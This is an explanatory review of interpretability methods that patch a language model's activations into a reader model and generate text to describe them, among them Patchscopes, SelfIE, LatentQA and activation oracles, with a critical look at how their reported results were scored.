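# Reading a language model's activations by patching them and generating text

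## What does it mean to read a model by patching an activation and generating text?

A large language model takes in text and computes with long lists of numbers to produce more text. Those numbers hold a good deal of information about what the model is processing and what it will write next, but a person can't understand them just by looking at them. In the last few years, researchers have tried copying one of these lists from a running model, inserting it into a second run of the same model or another one, and letting the second run generate text. They then treat the text as a description of what the numbers encoded. How far to trust that description is in dispute, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing exactly what researchers copy, where they insert it, and what else the second run computes.

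### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into units of text called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside models, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

Each token then becomes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the vector has 1,600 entries. It passes through a stack of layers (48 in that model). Each layer receives a vector $x$, computes an update $f(x)$, and passes on the sum, $x + f(x)$, which has the same length. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the vectors at one token position form a kind of running state for that token, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the residual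 stream at one layer and one position, written $h_i^{\ell}$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$. A prompt of 20 tokens in a 48-layer model therefore yields 960 activations, and a researcher could copy any of them.

Every layer contains an attention mechanism, which brings information from other positions into the current one. A position can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, but not on later ones. In "The United States has fifty states", the activation at "States" can carry the fact that the previous word was "United", but it can't draw on "fifty" because that word comes later.

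After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by its unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs again. It generates all the text discussed below this way, including the text that is supposed to describe an activation.

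### Probes and the logit lens

Before researchers generated text from activations, they read them in other ways, such as with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and outputs one of a fixed set of labels. To test whether the activation at a country's name encodes the country's currency, a researcher collects activations for many countries, labels each with the right currency, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. Accurate predictions on held-out examples are evidence that the activation encodes the currency.

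A probe can only choose among the labels it was trained on. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) object in *Patchscopes* that a probe needs training data for predefined classes, which is hard when there are very many classes or nobody knows them in advance. A currency probe, for example, cannot return "baht" unless baht was one of its labels, and it can never return anything other than a currency.

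The logit lens needs no training at all. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. The method is to take an activation from the middle of the model and treat it as if it came from the end:

$$\text{logits}_{\ell} = W_U h_{\ell}$$

This ranks the whole vocabulary, giving roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. On the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed GPT-2's prediction shifting from "oreceptor" in the middle layers to "oregressive" in later ones.

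In early layers, though, the top token is often nonsense, such as "Garland" in *interpreting GPT*. The post also explains why the method could fail. A model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer without losing information or changing its outputs, but multiplying a middle vector by $W_U$ would then give garbage. The additive structure of the layers works against this, which is probably why the lens succeeds as often as it does. Still, the method assumes that an intermediate activation is already in the format the output step expects, a limitation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls critical. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the failure in early layers as well established. In its experiments, the lens's top guesses in those layers came mostly from the tens of thousands of less common tokens, and the most likely explanation it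 offers is that there are so many of them.

One fix, the tuned lens, fits a separate mapping for each layer to translate that layer's vectors into the last layer's format. These mappings have to be trained, and the result is still a list of single tokens, so a person has to guess what the activation is about.

### Patching as a test

Patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run, or adding the second activation to the first. Researchers first used it to find out which activations a model's behaviour depends on, rather than to read activations.

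Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, which normally leads to "Rome", and overwrites one activation with the corresponding one from the Louvre run. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the swapped activation carried information about the landmark that the rest of the model used. A full experiment repeats this over many layers and positions. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt replaced the Louvre prompt, the same steps would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt.

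Inserting an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring only one does not produce the behaviour, but damaging either one breaks it. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and the way the altered prompt is constructed could also lead to quite different conclusions.

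### Patching as a read-out

Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed to use the same operation for translation. In the test, both prompts are of the same sort and the question is how the output changes. In a read-out, the second prompt is an instrument, worded so that the model will put the content of the inserted vector into words. One of their experiments goes like this:

1. The inspected model processes a source prompt, an ordinary sentence that mentions the United States. The researcher saves the activation at "States" from some layer, the source layer. "States" is the last token of the name and so the first position at which the whole name is available.
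2. The researcher writes a reading prompt, "The largest city in x", where "x" is only a placeholder.
3. A reader processes the reading prompt. Here the reader is a second run of the same model. At the injection layer, the researcher overwrites the activation at "x" with the saved one.
4. The reader computes its remaining layers and generates up to 20 tokens. The researcher looks for "New York City" among them.

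In symbols, step 3 is $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$, where the starred letters give the position and layer in the reader. In this experiment, $f$ leaves the vector unchanged. When the vector is patched from one model into another, $f$ can be a learned mapping from the first model's vectors to the second's.

In principle, this set-up solves both problems with the older methods. The answer can be any string of words, so nobody has to list the possible classes in advance. The vector also doesn't have to be in the last layer's format, because it is patched into an earlier layer of the reader model and the remaining layers process it from there.

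The reader receives only one vector from the source prompt, so anything it generates about that prompt must either come from the vector or be a guess. The vector may contain information about more than the word "States". If the sentence mentioned New York before the United States, attention may already have carried that information into the activation.

What the run does not isolate is the reader's contribution, because the reader goes on computing after the insertion. Suppose the activation encodes "the United States" and nothing whatever about cities. The reader has learned from its own training that New York is the largest American city, and it can complete the sentence from there. "New York City" appears either way. <br>

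Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, so they claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation using the computation that follows. This doesn't guarantee that the activation stored all of it.

A successful read-out also can't replace a causal test. Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens to the layer-20 activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third. When they patched the same activation into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The top-ranked token therefore didn't predict the activation's effect in that context.

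### Readers with and without training

Patchscopes and the closely related method SelfIE use an ordinary language model as the reader, without training it for the task. LatentQA fine-tunes the reader on activations paired with questions and answers, and *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a more varied mixture of training tasks. Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) pair a model that describes an activation with a model that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close rebuild.

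Each of these readers is a language model and writes fluently whether or not it can get useful information from the activation. Judging a reading, the text a reader generates about an activation, therefore requires some specific terms.

A reading is faithful if it reports what the inspected model's activation encodes, not just something that sounds right. If a model were trained on doctored texts so that its activation at "States" encoded Chicago as the largest American city, the faithful reading would be "Chicago". "New York City" would be unfaithful, even though it is the correct answer.

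Privileged information is information available from a model's internals but not from its input text or from ordinary prompting. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, illustrate it with a person named Alice, whose country of origin the input does not give. If the inspected model has learned the country and the reader recovers it from the activation, the reading conveys something that the input text could not have supplied. If the activation passes on little more than the name, and the reader answers from what it knows about Alice itself, the reading conveys nothing privileged, even when the country is correct. (The example is a little looser than the definition, since one might also get the country by asking the inspected model. A fact that a model has learned to withhold when asked would be a stricter case.)

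A confabulation is a specific claim in a reading that is false or has no basis in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one from a text about Korean historical records. According to the reading, the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the text never mentioned this source.

### "Target model" has two opposite meanings

These papers use some of the same terms differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "target model" for the model that receives the activation and writes the text, but most later authors use it for the model being inspected. The meaning of "target prompt" has shifted in the same way. To avoid confusion, this report uses "inspected model" and "reader", and the table matches them to each paper's terms.

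| Paper | Inspected model | Text it processes | Reader | Text given to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | source model | source prompt | target model | target prompt |
| Li and colleagues | target model | input | verbalizer | interpretation prompt |
| Karvonen and colleagues | target model | target prompt | activation oracle | oracle prompt |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | target LLM | context | activation verbalizer | fixed prompt |

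## How well does a model read activations without any training?

Ordinary language models aren't trained to explain vectors from their own middle layers. The first experiments with untrained readers, from 2023 and 2024, tested whether a model could do this without further training, using skills it already has, such as repeating, completing and summarising text. These skills are often enough to read simple facts about a well-known name, at least when the reader is a second run of the inspected model. Results are weaker for other kinds of content, and much of the early evidence comes from small or lenient tests.

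### Five choices define a Patchscope

Four things determine which activation a researcher is reading: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$, the inspected model $\mathcal{M}$ and the source layer $\ell$. Ghandeharioun and colleagues define a Patchscope as five further choices, $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$, about what to do with that activation:

- $T$ is the reading prompt.
- $i^*$ is the position in the reading prompt where the vector goes.
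- $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^{d^*}$ is a mapping applied to the vector first, where $d$ and $d^*$ are the vector lengths in the two models.
- $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the reader.
- $\ell^*$ is the injection layer.

Several older methods are particular settings of these five. For the logit lens, the reader is the inspected model, $f$ leaves the vector unchanged, and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. Only the unembedding step comes after the last layer, so the reading prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens has the same settings except that $f(h) = A^\ell h + b^\ell$. Researchers fit the matrix $A^\ell$ and the vector $b^\ell$ on a set of sample texts $s$ by minimising

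$$\sum_s \lVert A^\ell h_s^\ell + b^\ell - h_s^L \rVert^2,$$

which is the squared distance between the translated activation and the activation that the model really reaches at its last layer $L$.

This notation makes untried combinations easy to spot, though Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't count it as a contribution in itself. Most earlier methods either moved the activation straight to the last layer or kept the same prompt in both runs, so hardly anyone had explored what a different reading prompt could do.

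One exception was *Future Lens*, in which Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single activation in GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) carries information about tokens beyond the next one. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" to the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the same layer ($\ell^* = \ell$), and checked whether the continuation was the same.

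They scored each token separately and supplied the earlier tokens of the original continuation. This makes the task easier, because the reader already had "New" when predicting "York". A bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it and never receives the activation, gets 20.1% of these second tokens right.

The hand-written prompts did no better than that. With activations from layer 14, they recovered 21.8% of second tokens when the source text ended in a token of fewer than four characters, and 18.0% when it ended in a longer one. Pal and colleagues then trained a prompt for each layer. They kept the model frozen and optimised ten vectors, used in place of the reading prompt's words, to bring the reader's predictions as close as possible to the original run's. Accuracy rose to 46.9% for the shorter final tokens and 52.1% for the longer ones.

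The activations therefore held information that the hand-written prompts did not reveal, so a poor reading is weak evidence that an activation lacks information. But the good results needed 10,000 training examples and came only from texts where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

### Recovering the model's next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first set an untrained reader against the logit lens and the tuned lens on the lenses' own task, which is to recover from an intermediate activation the token that the model will finally predict. Their reading prompt contained a few random tokens, each repeated after an arrow:

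$$tok_1 \to tok_1;\; tok_2 \to tok_2;\; \ldots;\; tok_k$$

A model that continues this pattern will repeat whatever comes last. The researchers replaced the last token's activation with the one they wanted to read, inserting it at the layer it came from. They tested this "token identity" prompt on 2,000 text samples in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters: LLaMA2, Vicuna, GPT-J and Pythia. They used another 10,000 samples to fit the tuned lens's mappings.

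From layer 10 upwards, the token identity prompt matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens did, in all four models. The largest gain was 98%, presumably relative, in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, every method did badly, and the prompt did about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

The choice of random tokens hardly affected the results. Removing the repetition pattern and patching the activation into a single token after some padding generally made them worse.

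Part of the gain probably comes from the model's later layers. The lenses skip the layers between the activation and the output, or replace them with one linear step. With the token identity prompt, the activation goes back into the layer it came from, and the model applies all its remaining layers to it. So the experiment shows that an activation from, say, layer 18 often contains enough information to determine the prediction without the rest of the source prompt, but not that the model had already computed that prediction at layer 18.

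### Extracting facts about a name

The prompt "The largest city in x" comes from an experiment on many kinds of facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran it on GPT-J and kept only facts that the model produced within 20 tokens when asked in words. They then drew five Wikipedia passages for each name to use as source prompts. This left 12 tasks with 1,453 examples.

For comparison, a separate logistic regression probe was trained on each layer. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over all source layers. A reading counted as correct if the answer appeared with at least one injection layer, which is a lenient rule.

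| Task | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | neither |
| Fruit, outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patchscope |
| Object's broader category | 65.6 | 54.8 | probe |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patchscope |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patchscope |
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patchscope |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patchscope |
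| Country of a food | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patchscope |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | neither |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | neither |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 | neither |

The untrained Patchscope beats the probe on six tasks and loses to it on one, but its widest margins reflect the probe's weaknesses as much as its own strengths. Six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and the probe trained on only two thirds of them at a time. Most companies also have a CEO whom no other company shares, so a probe tested on a new company usually can't give the right answer, because that CEO's name was not among its training labels. On seven further tasks, including naming a country's capital and a person's father, the probe scored exactly 0%, while the Patchscope scored between 14% and 68%.

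These margins reflect a practical advantage, but they are weak evidence that the reader extracts more from the activation than a well-trained probe would. The comparison is fairer for the phase of a substance, where there are only a few labels to learn, and the Patchscope still scores 18 points higher.

The Patchscope consistently beat the probe at early source layers, and nearly all of its losses came at late ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late activations shift towards predicting the next token, which makes other facts about the name harder to extract but doesn't necessarily remove them.

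Li and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got lower scores. They averaged over source layers 1 to 15 and again counted an answer as correct if any injection layer produced it. Without training, the model correctly identified 31% of currencies, 21% of foods' countries of origin and 73% of athletes' sports. Its average over six tasks was 38%, well below its score when given the source prompt as text.

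### Following a name through the layers

Probes and lenses give little insight into how a model puts a name together from its parts. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last token is part of "Wales", and attention has to bring in the earlier words before the activation there can represent the person. To follow this, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a reading prompt with three names and short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung), followed by "x". A reader that continues the pattern will describe whatever they patch into "x". With Vicuna 13B as both inspected model and reader, the description changed as follows:

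| Source layer | Reading | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns or queens consort | a princess, unspecified |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales" | Princess of Wales, unspecified |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles | Diana |

The last column is the researchers' interpretation. The sequence fits what attention should do, with the activation at "Wales" taking in information from words further and further back.

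Other examples show why such readings need care. When Pythia 12B processes "Alexander the Great", the first layer's activation gives "Great Britain", and the next ones give the Wall Street crash of 1929 and the Great Depression. Alexander appears at layer 5. The early activation may encode little more than the word "Great", which the model generating the text completes with a common continuation. "Great Britain" therefore need not mean that the model briefly took the name for a country. The layer 1 readings of "Will Smith" support this explanation, since they are the Smithsonian in Vicuna and the gun maker Smith & Wesson in Pythia. The readings track fairly well how many words of the name the activation encodes.

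The quantitative version covered the 200 most popular and 200 least popular names in a question-answering dataset. The researchers counted the word sequences each description shared with the one on Wikipedia. In Vicuna, this overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, perhaps because traces of the placeholder "x" interfere when the injection comes late. Rare names scored much lower than popular ones. That could mean that the activations encode less about them or that the reader has less to say about them, and the overlap measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

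### Repairing two-step questions

A model may know that Microsoft created Visual Basic Script and that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching to connect the two steps:

1. Vicuna 13B processes the second half, "the company that created Visual Basic Script", without access to the first half. The activation at its last token should now encode Microsoft.
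2. The researchers patch that activation into the last position of "The current CEO of".
3. The model continues from there, with the answer to the first step in place of its description.

This gave the right answer in 50% of cases, compared with 19.57% for ordinary generation and 35.71% for generation after the instruction "Let's think step by step".

The comparison strongly favours patching. Patching was counted as solving a case if any pair of source layer and injection layer produced the answer within 20 tokens. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers and therefore 1,600 such pairs, while ordinary generation had one attempt. The step-by-step baseline also had only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate reasoning.

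The sample was also small. Of 1,104 two-step questions, only 46 were ones where Vicuna could answer both steps separately, and 33 of those began by asking for the country of some food. So patching solved 23 cases and ordinary generation solved nine. The step-by-step baseline's 35.71% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 46, so it must cover a different number of cases (15 out of 42 would fit).

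The researchers built the questions themselves, so they knew where each one divided into two. They acknowledge this and call the test a proof of concept. Unlike reading alone, the test shows that the patched activation could stand in for the name "Microsoft" in a new sentence and the model would continue correctly. Injection worked best at layers 6 to 16. The researchers think that by the later layers, the model has finished processing "The current CEO of", so the new information arrives too late.

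### SelfIE: asking for a summary

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a very similar method at the same time. A chat model can summarise a message without special training, so they put an activation where the message would be. Their reading prompt was a user message containing a placeholder token repeated five times, followed by the start of the model's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They overwrote all five placeholders with the same activation at layer 3. Their main model was LLaMA-2-70B-Chat.

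SelfIE is a Patchscope with a general request as its reading prompt and one fixed injection layer. A prompt like "The largest city in x" tests for one fact the researcher has chosen. A request for a summary can reveal something unexpected, but the reading model can also add details that aren't in the activation. If the reading is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have encoded only the mountain, and the model may have added the rest because it was a likely continuation.

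Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each token $t_i$ of the reading:

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the reading prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the reading so far and $h$ is the inserted activation. The score is how much inserting the activation changes the token's probability. Once the reading includes "Mount Everest", "tourist attraction" may be about as likely without the activation as with it, so its score would be close to zero. The score can therefore identify padding, but it can't identify errors, because an activation may also raise the probability of a false word.

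Their main quantitative test used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each passage describes a series of actions, after which some object is in one of two states. The researchers took the activation at the last mention of the object and asked the reader to choose between the two states. It was right 60% to 80% of the time across source layers, and more often for later layers. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well. The researchers call the readings faithful on this basis, which is generous because guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

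Smaller reader models did worse because they more often failed to choose one of the two options. This happened in 27.17% of cases for the 7B model, 17.68% for the 13B model and 3.84% for the 70B model. Among the replies that did choose an option, all three sizes had similar accuracy, so some of the apparent failures to read an activation were failures to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues also used readings to decide how to edit a model. They wrote about 100 scenarios in which humans and aliens have competing interests, and told the model to value humans more. Before the edit, it put humans first in all 100 test scenarios. The researchers then looked for an activation that the reader described in terms of equality and adjusted layer 6 to produce it. Afterwards the model weighed both sides equally in 96 scenarios. When they used randomly chosen activations instead, it still put humans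 first in 95% of scenarios. The readings evidently helped to find an activation with the intended effect, but an activation taken from a sentence about equality would have been a harder comparison than a random one.

### Labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder

Untrained readers can also describe vectors that never occurred as activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into parts. It approximates each activation as

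$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec},$$

where most entries of $z$ are zero. Every column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction that belongs to one feature, ideally a single recognisable concept, and there can be hundreds of thousands of them. The usual way to label a feature is to collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model summarise what they share.

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, interpreted SAE features without using the texts. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced "X" with the feature's direction at layer 2. A direction has no natural length, so they had to choose an injection strength, which heavily affected the quality of the readings. They generated 32 readings per feature at different strengths and discarded features that scored low on an automatic check. A larger model, Llama 70B, then judged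 that the readings agreed with the existing labels about 51% of the time. Agreement was about 54% when it considered only the three readings that an automatic metric ranked highest.

The researchers examined 100 disputed features by hand to see whether the reading or the existing label was correct. On a lenient standard, only the reading was correct for 33 features and only the existing label for nine. Both were correct for 30, so the judging model was wrong to mark those as conflicts. On a stricter standard, the two methods were nearly even, at 20 and 21. The existing labels were a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few example texts per feature.

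The method tended to miss features that track spelling rather than meaning. For one feature, which was active only on words that start with "Char", it produced meanings that suggested "charity" or "charming". A different prompt, which told the model to repeat "X" four times, recovered such features to some extent.

A later comparison was less favourable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) applied SelfIE to features of Llama-3.1-8B, trying five injection strengths and keeping the best reading. A judging model scored each reading's similarity to the reference label from 0 to 100. SelfIE averaged 40.1, compared with 58.5 for copying the label of the most similar feature in a training set and 76.2 for a version of the same model trained for the task.

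The gap was much smaller for whole activations. The researchers had no reference labels for these, so a second model used each reading to predict how strongly other texts would align with the vector. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values, times 100. SelfIE scored 43.3, the copied labels 38.9 and the trained reader 49.7. One plausible reason for the smaller gap is that whole activations look like what the model's layers normally receive, while isolated feature directions don't.

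Researchers have since trained readers to label features as well. In *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, the reader receives only the feature's direction and a fixed prompt.

### Reading one model with another

A larger reader might express more of what a small model's activation encodes, provided that $f$ can translate between the two models.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had a larger model read a smaller one's activations within two model families, Vicuna and Pythia, using affine mappings like those of the tuned lens. With the best combinations of layers, the larger model's output matched the smaller model's next-token prediction about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Injecting the activations into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

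In the test with names and descriptions, Vicuna 13B generally described Vicuna 7B's activations better than the 7B model did, for both popular and rare names. The larger model may have scored higher simply because it knows more about the people and places it recognises, since the score measures overlap with Wikipedia. In the Pythia family, the 6.9B model already wrote better descriptions than the 12B model, and using the larger model as the reader brought no comparable benefit.

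Reading activations is harder when the two models come from different families. Li and colleagues had Ministral-8B-Instruct read activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six of the fact-extraction tasks. They tested Ministral untrained, using an affine mapping, and also after training it directly on Llama's activations with the LatentQA method.

The trained reader's accuracy fell sharply. Llama had scored between 0.41 and 0.84 on the six tasks when reading its own activations, while Ministral scored between 0.00 and 0.20. On currencies, accuracy fell from 0.79 to zero. For this test, the researchers fixed one source layer and one injection layer. Under that restriction, the untrained reader scored only 0.04 to 0.22 even when Llama read its own activations. Ministral scored about as poorly, at 0.00 to 0.14, so the test provides little evidence about whether untrained readers can work across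 model families.

Li, Guo and colleagues found a less complete failure, and their results help show where the difficulty lies. They trained several readers to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, then also tested them on whole activations, which the readers had not been trained on. Readers with a different vector length received the vectors through a learned linear projection. The scores are the same two as before.

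| Trained reader | Feature labels | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the inspected model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection started at random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |

A closely related model reads the inspected model's activations as well as the inspected model does. Qwen, which is from another family, does almost as well on the kind of vector it was trained on, but its score drops by more than half on whole activations.

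A reader model's size doesn't make up for a poor projection. The 70B model is the largest reader in the table, and it has the lowest scores when its projection is randomly initialised. Training the projection first to match Llama-3.1-8B's activations to the 70B model's own activations on the same text nearly tripled its score on whole activations, but the score was still below the 43.3 that an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached.

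## What changes when the reader is trained to answer questions?

An untrained reader's early layers normally receive vectors that stand for words, but the researcher gives them a vector from the middle of a model, a kind of input they weren't trained on. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put such a vector in place of a word in an untrained copy of the inspected model, the copy wrote nonsense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this mismatch as inherent in Patchscopes-style methods.

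The obvious remedy is to train the reader on activations. This requires many activations paired with correct descriptions, which nobody can write just by inspecting the activations. Trained readers differ mostly in how researchers have worked around this problem.

### LatentQA: planting the answer in advance

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, planted the information themselves. If a model has just received an instruction to talk like a pirate, its later activations probably encode something about pirates, and the researcher knows the right answer beforehand. The 2026 version of *LatentQA* describes the procedure:

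1. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate." Some instructions set a persona or a goal, and others supply a piece of information.
2. The same model adds a user message that doesn't mention the instruction ("What color is the sky?") and a reply that follows it ("It be blue, matey").
3. It then writes questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour. "How will the assistant speak?" gets the answer "Like a pirate".
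4. The inspected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processes the conversation, and the researchers save its activations from layer 15.
5. The reader, a copy of the inspected model, receives a row of placeholder tokens and then the question. The researchers overwrite the placeholders with the saved activations at the first layer.
6. They adjust the reader so that the known answer becomes more probable.

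The last step used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training set had 16,732 examples.

If the reader always received the activations of the instruction, it could learn to copy the word "pirate" from them. For two of the three kinds of example, Pan and colleagues therefore inserted only the activations from the user message, or from the message and the reply. The words "What color is the sky?" contain no hint of a pirate, but attention has carried some information about the instruction into their activations, and the reader has to extract it to answer correctly.

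Inserting an activation from layer 15 at the first layer would be a strange choice with an untrained reader, because the activation looks nothing like that layer's usual input. A trained reader can learn to handle the difference, and inserting the activation early leaves more layers to process it. Pan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers, and this one generalised best.

In the main test, a hidden system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message) told Llama to pretend to be one of 25 famous people. The user messages were the same for every persona, so their wording didn't reveal which one Llama had been given. The reader answered a question about the persona using only the activations from those messages, and GPT-4 then used the answer to pick a name from the list. The method identified all 25 personas on a mixed list and 92% on a list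 of scientists. On the scientists, it beat SelfIE by 77 percentage points and GPT-4 by 19, although GPT-4 could read the whole conversation, including the replies. The scoring was lenient for every method because the researchers added another conversation and tried again after a wrong answer.

Size mattered a great deal here. With a 1-billion-parameter model as both inspected model and reader, accuracy on the scientists fell to 12%.

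Pan and colleagues also repeated six of the fact-extraction tasks from *Patchscopes*. Their reader averaged about 70%, compared with 32% for an untrained one, and on currencies the scores were 87% and 24%. None of these questions had appeared in training. Pan and colleagues report a similar advantage over linear probes, but that comparison is weak because the two methods did not read the same activations. They took the probes' scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on GPT-J.

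### Activation oracles: a recipe for arbitrary questions

LatentQA's training questions were nearly all about how an assistant behaves under some instruction, and other early trained readers were even narrower. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that would accept any question about any activation. Their activation oracle is also a copy of the inspected model with a LoRA adapter.

The reading prompt states the layer, then has one placeholder for each activation, then the question. For three activations from layer 18 of a film review, it could be:

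`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`

The question marks after the layer number are the placeholders. The layer number is there because the oracle trains on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the inspected model.

The researchers insert the activations after the reader's second layer. They don't overwrite what is there but add to it:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

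Here $h_i$ is the reader's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the activation to be read. Dividing $v_i$ by its length $\lVert v_i \rVert$ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ makes it as long as the vector it is added to. Activations from different layers vary in length, and so do other vectors, such as the difference between two activations. The formula adds them all at the same relative strength, so nobody has to tune the strength for each source. However, the oracle gets no information about the original vector's length.

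Karvonen and colleagues first replaced the reader's activations at the placeholders, as in LatentQA. During training, the reader's own activations there grew 20-fold with injection after the first layer and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. Adding length-matched vectors, rather than replacing the activations, fixed this.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Kind of training data | Examples | What the oracle has to do | Source of the right answer |
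|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens just before or just after the activations | The text itself |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Answer questions such as "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Describe how the assistant behaves | The planted instruction, from LatentQA |

The seven classification datasets cover true and false statements, relations between things, sentiment, gender, logical entailment, named entities and verb tense. Two thirds of these examples give the oracle only one activation, because an oracle given an activation for every token could recover the whole text and classify that instead. The researchers also varied which of the last few tokens the activation came from, because oracles trained on a single position generalised poorly.

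Context prediction needs no labels, so it can use any text. Karvonen and colleagues took half of their text from web pages and half from conversations. The oracle receives one activation or a run of up to 50, and has to write up to 50 of the neighbouring tokens (both limits are 20 in the paper's main text). It never has to write the tokens whose activations it receives, so it can't succeed by transcribing them.

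Training takes little compute. One run took about 10 hours on a single H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours of processor time on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. The same network can serve as both the inspected model and the oracle. It produces the activations with the adapter switched off and answers questions about them with the adapter on.

### Does variety in the training data help?

Karvonen and colleagues compared the untrained model with three oracles: one trained only on the system-prompt questions, one trained on those and the classification data, and one trained on the full mixture. They used several models and several tests, including held-out classification tasks and uncovering a model's secrets. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve pairings of model and test, and in the other two it scored within the margin of error of the best.

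Each added dataset also made the training set larger, which could explain the gain by itself. In a second experiment on Qwen3-8B, the researchers therefore trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first trained only on system-prompt questions and classification. The second had context prediction as 60% of its examples, which left far fewer questions with answers. It still did better on most tests, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better again.

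This is decent evidence for adding context prediction, but it covers only one model and one added dataset. It doesn't show that further variety would help. One attempt to add more, by training on questions about sparse autoencoder features, gave mixed results, and the researchers dropped it.

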